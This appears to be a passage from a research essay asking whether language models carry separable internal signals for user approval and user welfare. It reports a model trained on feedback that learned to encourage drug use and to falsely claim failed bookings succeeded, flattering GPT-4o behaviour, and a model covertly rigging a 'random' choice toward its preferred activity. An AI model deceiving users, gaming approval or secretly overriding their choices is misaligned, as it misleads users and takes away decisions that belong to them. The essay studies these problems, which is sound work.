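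Choi and colleagues apply the third definition to personalisation. An accurate user model helps a language model earn reward both by giving people suitable answers and by exploiting gaps in a rater's judgement. A fully informed user would presumably endorse the suitable answers and reject the exploitation.

This definition seems the best of the three because it lets users decide how much accuracy and outcomes matter to them. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody is fully informed, so experiments mostly use accuracy or outcomes instead.

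### What sycophantic answers do to people

A user's approval would be hard to distinguish from their interests if people always preferred the answers that served them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had ruled against the person asking, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

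| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to their source. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

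One of the experiments also varied the reply's tone. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement itself changed their judgement, which is a reason not to treat warmth as a measure of harm.

The evidence that these replies work against people's interests is stronger for the imagined disputes than for the real ones. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, and becoming more confident is a mistake only for someone who was wrong. The imagined disputes have a community verdict, but it reflects the norms of one Reddit forum, and all the participants lived in the United States. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference could come from criticism making people humbler than usual.

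### Training on users' approval

If people rate sycophantic answers more highly, training a model on their ratings should make it more sycophantic. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they repeatedly collected the latest model's conversations with these users, then trained it towards the replies the users rated best and away from those they rated worst.

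The researchers chose situations where winning the user's approval conflicts with serving the user's interests. In one, a user wants encouragement to take drugs or steal. In another, the user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

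Few real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to give them to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else, using background details in the prompt to tell the two groups apart. The trained model must therefore have represented something about which users would respond well, but the researchers didn't examine its activations. It may have learned to link certain personalities with certain replies without predicting anyone's reaction.

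The model was hard to correct. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies.

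Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several changes were made at once, the assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

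Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial had liked it. The trial measured ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage, all of which are closer to measures of approval than of users' interests. OpenAI's release tests did not check for sycophancy, so an update that raised approval but served users worse looked like an improvement. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

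Meta then published a deliberate attempt to train on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would add a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's assistant, as happens with about 0.1% of replies. They added this model's score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the score the larger of two weights, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the assistant learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

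Han and colleagues found that hearts from users generally correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Approval is therefore a reasonable guide to a user's interest in helpfulness but a poor guide to their interest in safety.

Their reward model also shows that a network can learn to predict approval. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But predicting an average over thousands of replies is much easier than predicting one person's reaction. The reward model was also a separate network trained for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chat model makes such predictions while it writes.

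### Two reporters that fit the same data

Even a probe trained to detect what serves the user could learn to detect what pleases them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the general problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. After some actions, the camera would still show the diamond even though a thief had taken it. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the theft, which nobody watching the camera could see.

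The researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide correct answers only for simple cases in which they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters fit those answers perfectly:

- The direct translator converts what the system represents about the vault into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as the answer.

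The person is right in every training case, so both reporters have the same loss and training may produce either. They disagree only when something fools the camera, which is when an honest answer matters. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

A probe for the user's interests has the same ambiguity. It might detect whether a reply would serve the engineer, or only whether it would seem good to her. Whenever she can recognise good advice, the replies that serve her are also the ones that seem good to her.

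The argument shows only that the wrong reporter could emerge. Christiano and colleagues plan for the worst case and reject any training method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Other attempts to favour the direct translator have also run into difficulties. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator responds to facts that the camera misses. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers too, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

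Users' interests are harder to handle than the diamond because what serves a user can be a matter of opinion, while whether a diamond is in a vault is not. They are easier in another respect, because an experimenter can create cases where the appealing answer is wrong, for example by inventing a restaurant and deciding when its lease ends.

### Three tests of separability

If a model has separate signals for what the user will approve of and what serves the user's interests, researchers should be able to read each signal when approval and interests conflict. Changing one signal should not alter the effect of the other. Both signals should also work on topics that weren't used to find them.

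Suppose the model tells the engineer, "Yes, this looks like a sound investment." An experimenter can keep that answer fixed while changing what she hopes to hear and the terms of the lease.

| | Lease has ten years left | Lease ends next year |
|---|---|---|
| She hopes to invest | Pleases and serves her | Pleases her only |
| She hopes for a reason to refuse | Serves her only | Does neither |

The experimenter then repeats all four cases with the reply "No, I would stay out of this", which reverses every entry. A probe that detects only warm words, only her hopes or only the lease will be right half the time. To do better, it has to use information about how the reply fits her hopes or the facts.

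It matters to vary pleasing and serving the user independently because the two usually coincide in ordinary conversations. Suppose they coincide in 90% of them. A probe trained to detect what serves the user might instead detect what pleases the user. It would then be right in 90% of ordinary conversations, in none of those where the two conflict, and in 50% of a balanced set where half the conversations conflict. A probe that did detect what serves the user, with 80% accuracy everywhere, would score lower on ordinary conversations and much higher on the balanced set, so a developer who chose by accuracy on ordinary conversations would choose the wrong probe.

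Simple methods of finding a direction have the same problem. Suppose a model adds a vector p to its activations when a reply pleases the user and a vector b when it serves the user, and that each happens in half of ordinary cases. Pleasing replies then make up 90% of the replies that serve the user and 10% of those that don't. The difference in means for benefit is

w = b + (0.9 − 0.1)p = b + 0.8p.

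Suppose b has length 1 and p has length 3, at right angles to b. A reply that only serves the user then scores w·b = 1, while one that only pleases the user scores w·p = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so flattery scores far higher than an unwelcome truth along the supposed benefit direction. In a balanced set the two shares are equal, so the p term disappears and w = b.

For the steering test, the experimenter removes one signal at a time and lets the model write its own reply. Removing the approval signal should stop the advice from depending on what the engineer hopes to hear, but not from depending on the lease. Removing the interests signal should do the reverse. If removing either signal weakens the influence of both her hopes and the lease, the experimenter hasn't separated the signals.

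The transfer test checks whether a probe relies on cues specific to one subject. A probe trained on investments might learn that the word "lease" signals bad advice, which would be useless in conversations about medicine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a related problem with probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A cut-off chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another.

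### Stated beliefs and the truth

The best evidence is for a separation between what the user says they believe and what is true. The experiments on opinion heads do well on both the conflict test and the steering test, because those heads carry the user's wrong answer and, without them, Llama mostly returns to the correct answer.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tests conflicts between a user's view and a model's own position on moral and policy issues, rather than on factual questions. It used a forced choice to find each model's position, then presented requests from users who leaned one way or the other. On policy questions, Ministral, an open-weight model, followed the user's lean almost perfectly, so its answers did not reveal its own position. A linear probe still identified that position with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

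The result also held across subjects, since a probe trained on one domain worked on others. *Advising or Convincing?* concludes that the way a user frames a request changes how much the model's position influences the answer, but not the position itself. The study shows that a model can agree with a user and still retain a conflicting signal. But that signal reflects the model's position in a policy debate, which isn't the same as what is true, and even less the same as what is good for the user.

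The evidence that stated belief can be separated from truth is fairly strong for reading and steering. It is mixed for transfer, because ordinary truth probes barely work on sycophantic lies.

### Wanting validation and wanting information

A user's wishes for validation and information correspond more closely to the user's approval and interests, but the evidence here is only partial. In their work on assumptions, Cheng and colleagues had models score the two wishes separately. The scores clearly differ between messages. When a user asked which First Lady owned a spaniel called Millie and tentatively suggested Laura Bush, Llama 3.3 70B scored the wish for information at 1.0 and the wish for validation at 0.2. When another user was upset because her boyfriend had deleted every photo of her, GPT-4o scored the wish for validation at 0.8.

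These examples also show why the probes haven't passed a proper conflict test. A trivia question and a message about a painful relationship differ in almost every word, so a probe can tell them apart without distinguishing a wish for facts from a wish for comfort. A better test would include frightened people who want only the facts and people who ask dry factual questions because they want comfort.

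The steering results are also only partial evidence, because steering these assumptions changed how comforting the replies were much more than it changed whether they accepted the user's premises.

Wanting information is different from benefiting from it. People in distress may want comfort and also need someone to question their interpretation of events. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that models trained on labels that reward affirmation learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It cites reports of delusional spirals in which users expressed fear or doubt about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting mundane explanations. An assistant could have comforted these people and offered a mundane explanation in the same reply. A useful signal of users' interests would distinguish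 that reply from one that only comforts.

### Welfare and approval

No published study appears to have probed a model for both the user's welfare and the user's approval on the same replies. The closest work concerns the model's own preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read these preferences from early layers, with a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, and did better in the middle and later layers. A probe for the user's welfare might pick up the model's preferences by mistake, because a model may prefer whatever it judges to be good for people.

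*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely what pleases the user and what serves the user can overlap. The researchers had models rate how much they liked 100 leisure activities around Los Angeles, from hikes to hunting trips. They then asked the models to pick one activity from a pair at random, on behalf of friends who couldn't agree. Most models more often picked the activities they had rated highly.

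The models might have picked activities to protect the friends rather than to follow their own preferences. To check this, the researchers also had the models score how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. The table gives each score's correlation with how often the model picked an activity, followed by the partial correlation controlling for the other score.

| Model | Preference | User welfare | Preference, controlling for welfare | Welfare, controlling for preference |
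|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The partial correlation is

(r_ps − r_ws r_pw) / √[(1 − r_ws²)(1 − r_pw²)],

where p is preference, w is welfare, s is the selection rate and r is the correlation between each pair. The published figures for GPT-5.5 imply that its preference and welfare scores had a correlation of about 0.81. Putting that into the formula gives

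(0.82 − 0.80 × 0.81) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.81²)] ≈ 0.49.

The two scores have a correlation of 0.81, so only about a third of the variation in one is independent of the other (1 − 0.81² = 0.34). The experiment can separate preference from welfare only by using that third. GPT-5.5's two partial correlations have 95% confidence intervals of 0.33 to 0.63 and 0.22 to 0.56, so we can't tell from the data which score matters more. The correlation between the scores is also close to that in the invented example of the two probes, since two balanced yes-or-no labels that agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8.

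A few unusual activities help separate the preference and welfare scores. A slaughterhouse tour scored low on preference but average on welfare, and models rarely picked it, which fits preference better. Betley and colleagues conclude that preference usually explains the models' choices better, but that they can't rule out welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception, with choices that fit welfare better.

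Controlling for a correlated score has the same weakness as subtracting positive emotion from an approval-seeking direction, because what remains may no longer represent the concept it is named after. It is better to choose examples in which the two scores differ than to subtract one afterwards. A hundred activities like touring a slaughterhouse, where appeal and wholesomeness differ, would be more informative than a hundred that mostly have both qualities or neither.

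*Value Leakage* is only an analogy for the question of user approval. Both of its scores are judgements the model stated, not measurements of its activations, and no users rated anything. Testing the question directly would require users' reactions, an independent measure of their welfare, and a control for the model's own preference.

Two existing projects could help test whether what pleases users can be separated from what serves them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares thumbs-up rates in real Claude conversations with a classifier's rating of how much each conversation might disempower the user. Conversations that users chose to rate therefore have both a label for approval and a rough label for the user's interests. The models that Williams and colleagues trained would make a good positive control, because the experimenters decided in advance which users would reward harmful encouragement.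 A method that can't find separate signals in those models is unlikely to find them in an ordinary assistant, where any conflict between pleasing and serving users is much weaker.

### Whether anyone can label a user's interests

People disagree about what is good for them, so there may be no correct label for a probe to learn. For example, the same criticism can seem harsh to one person and useful to another. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

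This objection is serious against a single standard of welfare but weaker against informed endorsement, which can vary from person to person. An experimenter could have the engineer rate a reply, tell her about the lease, and ask her to rate it again. If her rating drops sharply, the reply pleased her without serving her by her own standards. In the second rating, people may judge too harshly in hindsight or defend a choice they have already made, and the rating covers only facts that the experimenter knows. But the method produces a label without requiring everyone to agree about how to live.

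Experimenters could also start with cases where one reply is more accurate, leads to better outcomes and is the one users would endorse if well informed, but users approve more of a different reply. A probe that can't distinguish what pleases from what serves in these cases isn't worth trying on contested questions, such as whether to leave a marriage, though a probe that can might still fail on them.

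### Whether the probe would learn the annotators' opinion

A probe trained on annotators' labels may learn what annotators think is good for a user rather than what is actually good for them, which is the human simulator problem again. Suppose annotators see only the text of each reply and wrongly approve 10% of replies because the text doesn't reveal a problem. A perfect probe for the user's interests would match only 90% of the labels, while a probe for the annotators' opinion could match all of them. Training would therefore select the probe for their opinion.

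Annotators may also be poor at noticing sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who describe the models this way would probably label many flattering replies as beneficial.

The best way to check that a probe isn't simply reproducing a casual reader's opinion is to know where the annotators are wrong. If the replies are about a lease, for example, one group could label them without seeing the lease and another could label the same replies after reading it. A probe trained on the informed labels passes the test if its predictions match the informed group's labels on new subjects, even where the uninformed group would be fooled. Labels based on later outcomes would be a further check, because they don't depend on how the reply sounds.

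This comparison works only when someone has the missing information. If a model represents a risk that no annotator knows about, there is no informed group to compare it with, so the worry about the human simulator remains. This may not be a problem yet for ordinary advice about money, health and relationships, since an experimenter can usually arrange for one group to know more than another.

### Whether acting on the signal would be paternalistic

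A model with a working signal for the user's interests could use it to override what the user asks for. The engineer might understand every risk of the investment and still want to make it to support her friend. A model that kept steering her away would be treating a legitimate choice as an error.

*Value Leakage* includes a small example of what that might look like. The researchers asked models to choose at random between activities for a group of friends, and gave some models a clock to help. Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing Mount Baldy far above an evening of bottle service at a nightclub, read the time before deciding how to turn it into a choice. It used different rules on two runs and chose the mountain both times, though the friends would have thought the choice was random. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may steer people towards activities the models regard as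 safer or better for them, even when asked not to.

A model can also appeal to the user's welfare while giving harmful advice. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by saying that the advice would help the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but it shows that a model can describe a reply as good for someone while giving it for other reasons. A signal that tracks this language would therefore be a poor guide to the user's interests.

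Much of the danger comes from acting on the signal secretly. A developer could use it only to check an update before release, and investigate if predicted approval rises while predicted benefit falls. This check might have raised doubts about the GPT-4o update without affecting any conversation. Within a conversation, the model could mention the lease, explain why it matters and let the engineer decide. She can then say that she already knew, or that she would rather help her friend than protect her savings. If the model instead acts on a prediction that she would agree, without telling her, she cannot correct it.
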